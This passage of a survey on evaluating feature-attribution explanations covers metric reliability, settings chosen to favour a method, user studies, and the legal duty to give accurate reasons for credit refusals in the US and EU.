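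The researchers measured four properties from Nauta and colleagues and added a fifth, conveyance, which is how reliably uncertainty about a feature shows up in its attribution. One metric of conveyance, relative rank improvement, measures whether a feature moves up the ranking when it is made abnormal. The other, uncertainty conveyance similarity, compares the attributions with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty spreads through the network.

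The table shows how closely the method rankings from different test cases agree, where 1 means identical rankings. The data are handwritten digits and wine measurements with 11 features.

| Metric | Property | Wine | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test | correctness | 0.845 | 0.261 |
| Repeatability (rank correlation) | consistency | 0.762 | 0.527 |
| Relative input stability | continuity | 0.136 | 0.280 |
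| Relative rank improvement | conveyance | 0.618 | 0.025 |
| Uncertainty conveyance similarity (rank correlation) | conveyance | 0.862 | 0.847 |

The deletion test was reliable on the wine dataset but not on the digits dataset, so a researcher can't assume that a metric found reliable in one study will be reliable on new data. Relative input stability did poorly on both. On the wine dataset, a few extreme values accounted for most of its average, and Schiller and colleagues advise against using the average for this metric.

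On the wine data, the deletion scores of different methods rose and fell together from case to case, with a correlation of 0.821. This counts as high inter-method reliability, but it could also mean that the score depends mainly on the test case and only slightly on the explanation. Schiller and colleagues do not treat low inter-method reliability as a failure, because different methods may do well on different cases.

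The experiment on wine also tested validity. In theory, LIME and sampled Shapley values should be unsuitable for uncertainty attributions, because their own randomness adds to the variance. A valid metric should therefore give them worse scores than the three deterministic methods. Most metrics did, though the deletion test only by a small margin. But relative input stability, where lower is better, gave sampled Shapley values the best scores, 4.5 to 4.9, compared with 24 to 46 for the deterministic methods.

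Two measures of repeatability gave opposite results for the same Shapley attributions. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, was about 0.96 between runs, which is nearly perfect, but the rank correlation was about 0.01. This is probably because the attributions were almost equal for all 11 features. Their entropy was 2.38, close to the maximum of ln 11, or 2.40. Two nearly uniform lists point in nearly the same direction even if the order of the features is random. Near-uniform attributions also have little room to change, which may explain the good stability score.

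### Noise, disruption and scale

Earlier work on explanations of predictions had raised similar doubts. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, a tool that tests whether a metric gives nearly the same result after a minor change to the input or model and a clearly different result after a disruptive one, as it should. In the loan example, changing the weight for income or savings from 0.6 to 0.601 would be a minor change, and replacing all the weights with random numbers would be a disruptive one.

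The requirement to react to disruption doesn't suit every metric of correctness. If the bank scrambles the loan weights and recalculates the exact Shapley values, the new values are just as correct for the new model, so a perfect measure of correctness should give the same score as before. Consistent with this, Fel and colleagues' deletion-based measure did not fall when they added noise to networks' weights. A clearer test keeps the model fixed and damages the explanation, for instance by swapping the values for savings and account history, which should make the score worse. Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity this way.

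Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) showed the problem on a larger scale in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics across different models and datasets, for a total of 7,560 combinations. They found a high risk that conflicting metrics would make method rankings unreliable.

### Choosing settings to get a result

Every metric has settings, and there is usually no right answer to show which are best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) showed in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that a researcher can exploit this by making innocent-looking changes that greatly alter the results.

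In the loan example, someone who wants to promote Shapley values can report the faithfulness correlation for pairs of features, which is +1, while a critic can report it for single features, which is −1. Both would be using a published metric correctly, and a reader who saw only one result would have no reason to suspect the other.

Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking methods across many settings instead of one. Møller and colleagues did something similar on a small scale for insertion and deletion. For one image network, ConvNeXt, they subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, using three ways of replacing pixels:

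| Pixels replaced with | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| a blurred version | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The three methods rank in the same order here with every choice, but the size of the lead varies. Ra-NEM is ahead of RISE by 0.199 with zeros but only 0.063 with blurring, so reporting only the result with zeros would make the difference look about three times as large.

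Another safeguard is to choose the settings by a rule that doesn't involve the explanations. Saifullah and colleagues replaced random portions of each document, from 10% to 80%, with several candidate values, then used the value that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every candidate removes information, so any extra damage probably comes from making the input unfamiliar to the model. This rule prevents anyone from picking a value because it favours a particular explanation method. However, it could also select a value that does little damage only because it leaves some of the information in place.

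### Training a method on its own test

Møller and colleagues trained an explanation method, Ra-NEM, to do well on the insertion and deletion curves later used to evaluate it. During training, a second network ranks the pixels of a photo. The program keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, where k is chosen at random, and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred version of the photo or noise. The ranking is scored by how well the original classifier still recognises the photo. In effect, the ranking network is trained on the insertion test with random stopping points.

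Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photos and tested on 1,000 others. Its average score, again insertion minus deletion, was 0.494, compared with 0.455 for IBA (averaged over only three of the four networks), 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. Ra-NEM came first on three networks but fifth on the fourth, VGG16, where it scored 0.139 lower than RISE. Training for the test therefore didn't guarantee the best result. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts the ranking for a new photo in one pass, while most of its rivals query the classifier about that photo.

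The high scores show correctness only if the curves measure it. The researchers explicitly present their approach as principled on the assumption that faithfulness, as the curves define it, is desirable. But optimising a ranking for the test will also exploit any flaw in it. In the loan example, the ranking that scores best on insertion puts account history above savings, and it scores worst on deletion when the top-ranked features are removed first.

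Using both curves is a limited safeguard here. In the formulas that Møller and colleagues give, the areas under the two curves add up to 1 if both use the same replacement value, so the curves provide separate evidence only because one uses zeros and the other uses blurring. Comparing noise, zeros and blurring is also a limited safeguard, because Ra-NEM was trained with all three.

Møller and colleagues also report the smallest share of pixels that must be replaced to change the predicted class. On ResNet-50, it was 16.8% for Ra-NEM, 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for integrated gradients. Minimizing this share wasn't the training goal, but measuring it is another removal test that also replaces pixels with zeros.

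Ra-NEM's maps change little with noise and a lot when the model's weights are scrambled. This evidence is more independent because Ra-NEM wasn't trained for either result. It shows that the maps are steady and depend on the model, but a wrong map can be both. Better tests of correctness would use a hand-built network with known reasoning, or a replacement that Ra-NEM had never seen, such as content from a generative model.

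### Faulty instruments or different questions

If two metrics of correctness disagree, at least one may be flawed, or both may work well but measure different things. Researchers need to know which is the case, because they should fix or drop a flawed metric, while the choice between two good ones depends on what the reader wants to know.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is of the second kind. They write each metric in a common form,

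faithfulness = A [ ℓ(ω) ].

Here ω is a comparison between the original input and an altered one, ℓ assesses how well the model's response fits the explanation, and A combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations:

| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts as success | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | attributions predict the change in score | average |
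| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features removed | larger sums of attributions go with larger drops | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | the score falls | average |
| AOPC | top features removed step by step | the score falls | average |
| PGI | top features altered | the score changes | average |
| Sufficiency | only named features kept | the score stays high | average |
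| Insertion | top features restored step by step | the score is high | average |
| PGU | other features altered | the score stays the same | average |

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both test whether attributions match changes in the score. Comprehensiveness, AOPC and PGI test whether the model depends on the highlighted features. Sufficiency, insertion and PGU test whether those features are enough on their own.

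Shanklin and colleagues then consider three possible sources of disagreement. People might have different concepts of faithfulness, for example if one person wants the explanation to match the model's internal computation and another cares only about the model's behaviour. They might share a concept but make it precise in different ways. Or they might agree on what to measure but estimate it with different procedures. The paper argues that the eight metrics differ in the second way, because they all evaluate an explanation by the model's scores but test different claims.

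This argument is partly circular. The framework includes only metrics that use the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so it could not have revealed a metric with a different standard. It excludes tests that retrain the model, scramble its weights or examine its internal steps. The paper limits its conclusion to the kind of metric it includes, and the conclusion holds for those, but it doesn't show that everyone who uses the word "faithful" means the same thing.

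The paper's other argument doesn't depend on the framework. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and many explanations don't. If the bank names income and account history as the reasons for the loan applicant's score, it might mean that the score depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Together they are enough to give the full 0.9, but the score depends on them only weakly, because it stays at 0.7 without them. Until someone settles which the bank meant, there is no answer to whether the explanation is faithful. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete without the explanation's purpose and use.

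The loan example supports their main point. Comprehensiveness ranks {A, B} above {A, C}, while sufficiency reverses the order. We know the model's formula and compute both metrics exactly, with no sampling error, so the disagreement can't come from faulty measurement.

But an explanation can make a definite claim without a named use. A solver can check the rule "if A, approve" regardless of who will read it, and an exact Shapley value can be correct or incorrect once the baseline is known. The use determines whether the claim is worth making, such as whether an average over all feature orders helps an applicant who is about to lose a job. The argument for naming a use is therefore strongest for bare lists of features and for heat maps without a stated meaning.

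The intended use may also leave some choices open. In their case study of notices to refused credit applicants, Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to guide the choice of reference applicant, but conflicting reasons about how to treat features that act together.

Some metrics are bad for any use. A monotonicity test that gives nearly every explanation a 0, for example, can't help anyone choose between them. One way to identify such metrics is to test each one on explanations known to be right or wrong with respect to the property it is meant to measure. A sufficiency test should rate features that reproduce the model's score higher than random ones. If two metrics pass such tests and still disagree, they probably measure different properties.

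The two conveyance metrics of Schiller and colleagues are a less certain case. On wine, the correlation between the two metrics was between −0.11 and 0.09 for each method, which the researchers take to mean that they capture different aspects of conveyance. This is plausible for wine, where both metrics ranked the methods fairly consistently. On digits, relative rank improvement was almost random from one image to the next. It was also negative for every method, so the features that should have moved up the ranking moved down. Noise would also produce a lack of correlation, and it seems the more likely explanation for digits.

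### Reporting the scores

A reader can interpret a score only if the report gives the details that could have changed it. The checklist by Sarpong and Commey includes the exact output being explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the number of samples and the random seeds. It also includes whether the attributions were normalised, clipped, smoothed or converted to absolute values before being displayed. It requires at least one randomisation test, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric.

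Several metrics are more informative than one if they differ in ways that matter. AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation gave similar rankings in *DocXEval*, so reporting one of them with a test that doesn't remove features is more informative than reporting all three. Researchers should state what they take the explanation to claim when they use each metric. They should also list every metric they computed and explain why they dropped any. Otherwise, they could try ten and publish only the three that favour their method.

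The report needs both the scores of random explanations and an estimate of uncertainty for the differences between methods. Saifullah and colleagues found that many of the differences in their rankings were not statistically significant. For example, KernelSHAP ranked above integrated gradients on the completeness axiom, but the difference was not significant.

Combining all the scores into a single number hides these details and adds another arbitrary choice, the weights. Suppose a composite averages scores from 0 to 1 for correctness, consistency and continuity. A method that gives every loan applicant the same explanation might score 0.4 for correctness and 1 for the other two, for an average of 0.80. Exact Shapley values might score 1 for correctness and consistency but 0.3 for continuity, because they change when an applicant loses savings, for an average of 0.77. The constant explanation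 scores higher with these equal weights, but if correctness counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the Shapley values score higher, by 0.83 to 0.70.

An average can also count the same evidence several times. With equal weights, five strongly correlated metrics have nearly five times the influence of one independent metric. A composite score does not show where a method is weak, either. In *DocXEval*, attention rollout, which traces attention weights through a network's layers, ranked first for robustness but was among the worst on individual measures of complexity. If a report needs a composite, it should state the weights, the reason for them and the separate scores, so that readers with other purposes can choose their own weights.

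## Studies with people and the case of credit decisions

Even a reliable and valid metric may not show whether a better-scoring explanation helps anyone. To find out, experimenters have to give explanations to people and measure what those people then understand or decide.

### What listeners understood about a music recommender

In an experiment with a music recommender, Kulesza and colleagues varied the correctness of explanations, which they call soundness, separately from completeness. Each of the 17 participants named five artists for a playlist. The recommender searched about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 with the most similar tastes, took 20 more artists from their listening histories, and used 100 decision trees to choose up to eight songs. Participants listened to the songs with paper explanations in front of them. After each song, a researcher asked them why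 they thought the system had recommended it.

The soundness of the explanations depended on the sheet about the choice of song. The most truthful version showed a sample of the actual trees, the middle version showed one tree trained to imitate them, and the least truthful showed a tree with a single feature, such as loudness. Completeness depended on how much else the participants received:

| Soundness / completeness | Song sheet | Similar listeners shown | Recommender's confidence | Flow chart of the process |
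|---|---|---|---|---|
| high / high | actual trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| medium / medium | one imitation tree | 10 | yes | no |
| high / low | actual trees | 5 | no | no |
| low / high | single-feature tree | 15 | yes | yes |

The researchers scored understanding by counting each participant's correct statements about the recommender, subtracting the incorrect ones, and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Naming a song feature that the recommender used counted as correct, and naming one it had no access to, such as the tone of the singer's voice, counted as incorrect.

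Three of the four highest scores, including the top score of 8.4, came from the group with high soundness and high completeness. The group with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average. Participants in the two high-completeness groups named 5.5 valid and 4.6 invalid features on average, compared with 4.3 valid and 6.3 invalid features in the other two groups. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness.

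They also report that fewer participants understood how the recommender chose artists as soundness increased. The design can't support that claim, because no group had both low soundness and low completeness. Everyone with the least truthful sheet also had the flow chart, while half of the people with the most truthful sheet did not. The fair comparisons are between groups that differ in only one property. When soundness was high, the group with high completeness had the best scores and the group with low completeness had some of the worst. When completeness was high, lowering soundness reduced scores less. This supports the main conclusion, but each comparison involves only eight people. The scoring may also favour completeness, since people who receive more facts have more to repeat.

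Low soundness also reduced trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from the group with the single-feature trees, where one participant could not understand why loudness kept coming up on the sheet. But participants did not distinguish soundness from completeness in their ratings. Their ratings for accuracy and for including everything important differed by only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, and the group with high completeness and low soundness rated its explanations as slightly more sound than complete. Asking users is therefore a poor way to measure either property.

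### Automatic scores and human performance

A larger experiment tested whether attribution maps help people predict an image classifier's outputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 participants online. Each saw 15 images in three rounds of five, along with the classifier's outputs and, in most groups, attribution maps. After each round, they predicted the outputs for seven new images without maps. If the maps had been shown at this stage, a map that merely revealed the output would have received a perfect score.

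A method's usefulness is the accuracy of people trained with its maps divided by the accuracy of people trained without maps, combined over the three rounds. In the first of three tasks, a network told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. About 240 participants per task passed the quality checks, or roughly 30 per group.

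| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Raw gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input × gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The maps helped most with the huskies. By the last round, people trained with GradCAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the outputs, compared with 62.9% for people trained without maps. GradCAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map on that task. On the leaves, raw gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no map, but no method helped with the foxes.

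Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with scores on a deletion test. They describe the relation as weak and perhaps negative, because some of the least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores. The comparison has only 18 points, one for each of six methods on three tasks, and six of these come from a task where no method helped. The results show that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee a useful map, but they are too limited to establish that pursuing better scores makes maps less useful.

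Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to decide whether a classifier's label for an image was right. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw an attribution map, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. The classifier mislabelled many of the test images, some because the researchers had altered them to fool it.

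| Additional help | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map from an object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small part of an image that gives the label the highest score. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with either its maps or the similar images than with no help.

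The object detector highlights whatever object stands out, without using the classifier, so its maps can only be correct explanations by luck. Yet people did about as well with them as with GradCAM. But in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, maps made without using the model were of little or no use. This is probably because people in that experiment had to predict the classifier's output, which requires knowing how it works, while checking the label "lorikeet" mostly requires knowing what a lorikeet looks like.

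Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores. All three measure plausibility, because they rate how well a map matches a box that people drew around the object. For GradCAM on ImageNet the correlations with accuracy were 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22, and in all other cases they lay between −0.12 and 0.07. This is a reason to distrust such scores as a guide to usefulness, but it provides no evidence about metrics of correctness.

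### Ratings and the gap in user studies

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) confirms that automatic scores often differ from human judgments. It found only weak correlations between common metrics and people's ratings of counterfactual explanations. The correlations varied greatly between datasets, and combining several metrics did not reliably improve the match.

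A metric that disagrees with users' ratings may still be sound, since people can like an explanation that teaches them nothing. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared actionable explanations with "placebic" ones, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. Users were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whichever kind they received, and their satisfaction with it had almost no correlation with their errors in the test (−0.07). Users who were more satisfied with their practice session did make fewer errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did users who thought the explanations had more explanatory power (−0.32). How much ratings reveal about performance therefore depends on what users are asked to rate.

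Few user studies measure the properties that the automatic metrics are meant to capture. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 studies in which people used explanations from real models. Three assessed completeness, one with a metric, one in interviews and one with a questionnaire. Only one assessed correctness, with a metric rather than the users' answers. Three assessed continuity, and none assessed consistency. By comparison, 31 measured trust, and 25 assessed whether the explanation contained what users expected, which is close to plausibility.

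Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that consistency is missing because it is a mathematical property of the method, which researchers should check before they involve users. That order is sensible, and it applies to correctness too. But a study that gives every participant the same kind of explanation can't show whether a more correct one would have helped, and only four of the 82 studies compared explanation methods. Even understanding was usually self-reported, and just two studies used questionnaires to find out how participants thought the model worked.

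### Two readings of a weak correlation

The correlations may be weak because the metrics measure correctness poorly. Deletion tests, for example, sometimes give correct attributions low scores. If so, correctness itself could still be closely related to usefulness. Colin and colleagues can't rule this out, because they had no independent evidence of which maps were correct.

The other reading is that people need more than a correct explanation. Suppose participants learn that a loan applicant's Shapley values are 0.3 for income, 0.3 for savings and 0.2 for account history, with a baseline score of 0.1. They then have to predict the decision for someone who has only savings. They would naturally guess 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which means refusal, but the bank scores this person 0.7 and approves the loan. Participants who had read "approve if income or savings" would predict the approval. Both explanations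 are correct, but only the rule shows that income and savings can replace each other.

Colin and colleagues offer a similar account of the foxes. An attribution map shows which parts of an image the network used, but not which features of those parts. A participant who sees a highlighted ear can't tell whether the network responded to its shape, size or colour. To test this idea, they used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes. The maps were less useful when the regions were more alike, and on the foxes the similarity was high for every method. This fits the second reading, although three tasks are too few to rule out other differences between the tasks as the cause.

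The two readings are compatible, but a controlled experiment could separate them. Experimenters could build a model with known rules, then give some participants correct explanations and others explanations of the same length and format with deliberate errors. If the correct explanations led to better predictions but a metric scored both sets the same, the metric would be at fault. If both groups predicted equally badly, correctness alone would not be enough for that kind of explanation. Prediction would still be a limited measure of understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which measures how many of 20 AI decisions participants predict correctly, treats this ability as a minimal requirement and notes that it may not lead to better joint decisions by people and AI.

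### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

In the United States, a lender that turns down a credit application must by law send a notice stating the "principal reasons". The requirement dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. The official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, requires correctness, since the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It also requires a limited form of completeness, since lenders may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Lenders do not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

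The notices have two purposes. Lenders who have to give reasons should find it harder to discriminate, and applicants should learn where they fell short so that they can improve, or correct a mistake in their records. An incorrect explanation defeats the first purpose, because it could give a harmless reason for a refusal based on a protected characteristic.

In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. A 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B but kept the duty to give reasons. The law therefore still requires lenders to give accurate reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to find them in a machine-learning model.

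FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) evaluated software sold for this purpose by seven companies (ArthurAI, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI), along with several open-source tools. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to investigate whether the tools' output could help lenders manage their models as the law requires. FinRegLab notes that, to do this, a lender must be able to identify reliably what drives predictions for one applicant, for groups such as minorities, and for the model as a whole.

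A FinRegLab fact sheet reports that the tools "hold promise" and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent and responsible use. This verdict covers a varied group of products, so a lender would still need to test its chosen tool on its own model. A shorter paper by Blattner, Stark and colleagues, with the same title as the main report, concentrates on fairness and judges the tools by their "usability" for finding less discriminatory models. A tool could be useful for that and still give the wrong reasons for an individual refusal. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) discloses that the project's funders included JPMorgan Chase, a large lender.

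### When the largest shares are the wrong reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for writing refusal notices. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed it, and the company later sought to patent it. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant's risk with that of an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

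The example has four factors, with effects measured in log-odds of default. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) together raise the applicant's risk by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley values are therefore 2 each for credit history and utilisation, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a two-reason notice would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would remove the full 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the utilisation figure were a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

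Suppose the applicant's risk is 3.5 above the bank's limit. Correcting the utilisation alone would lead to approval, while correcting only one of the two named factors would not. Ranking factors by their individual effects fixes this problem but creates another:

| Factors in the notice | Largest reduction from correcting one | Reduction from correcting both |
|---|---|---|
| late payments, inquiries (largest Shapley values) | 3 | 5.5 |
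| credit history, utilisation (largest individual effects) | 4 | 4 |
| utilisation, late payments | 4 | 7 |

The last pair helps the applicant most, but neither ranking selects it. The pair also leaves out credit history, which contributed exactly as much as utilisation. A borrower can pay down a card much faster than they can lengthen a credit history, which could justify the omission in advice to the applicant but not in a description of the model.

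Individual effects also share a weakness with single deletion, because if either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, both get zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose individual effects as a general replacement. They conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking has to explain why a factor's share of the risk should decide whether the applicant is told about it.

They conclude more firmly that the reference applicant should be close to the standard for approval. An example in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

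The loan example supports this advice, with a complication. An applicant who has none of the three features scores 0.1. Compared with someone who has all three, the shortfall is 0.3 for income, 0.3 for savings and 0.2 for account history, although account history never affects a decision. Compared with an approved applicant who has only a steady income, the whole shortfall of 0.6 is attributed to income. This second comparison leaves out the irrelevant account history, but it also leaves out savings, which would have been just as good as income. A bank that wanted to mention both routes to approval would need two reference applicants.

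### What European law asks for

European law approaches the problem through several separate bodies of rules. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How should AI decisions be explained?*, worked out which of the Co-12 properties each of them requires:

| Legal task | Correctness | Completeness | Consistency | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company director checks whether an AI recommendation is plausible | yes | yes | yes | no |
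| A person seeks an explanation of an automated decision | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A manufacturer or seller looks for defects in a model | yes | no | no | no |
| A buyer proves what caused a defect | yes | yes | no | no |

The differences follow from the tasks. A manufacturer can run an inconsistent method several times and investigate all the results, whereas a refused applicant cannot choose between two conflicting explanations. The manufacturer also doesn't need a complete explanation if a partial one exposes the defect. Continuity is necessary only when someone wants to generalise from single explanations to the whole model.

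Correctness is the only one of the four properties that every task requires. Fresz and colleagues consider it among the hardest to achieve, since most explanation methods can't guarantee it. For the first three tasks, they accept agreement between several methods as a substitute, though they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correctness.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people, including credit applicants, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers have disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Fresz and colleagues argue that it does, citing a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. In that case, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that people should learn the reasons for a result, including the factors and their weights at an aggregate level. Fresz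 and colleagues therefore think counterfactuals alone may be insufficient and recommend combining them with feature attributions.

The court addressed the content of such explanations in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check, and the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person asking.

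The words "actually applied" make correctness part of the legal standard, as the American rule does. The judgment also leaves more room for counterfactuals than Fresz and colleagues expected. An applicant with only a long account history could be told that either a steady income or savings would have raised the score from 0.3 to 0.9. This correctly shows the applicant both ways to get the loan, which two Shapley values of 0.3 would not make clear.
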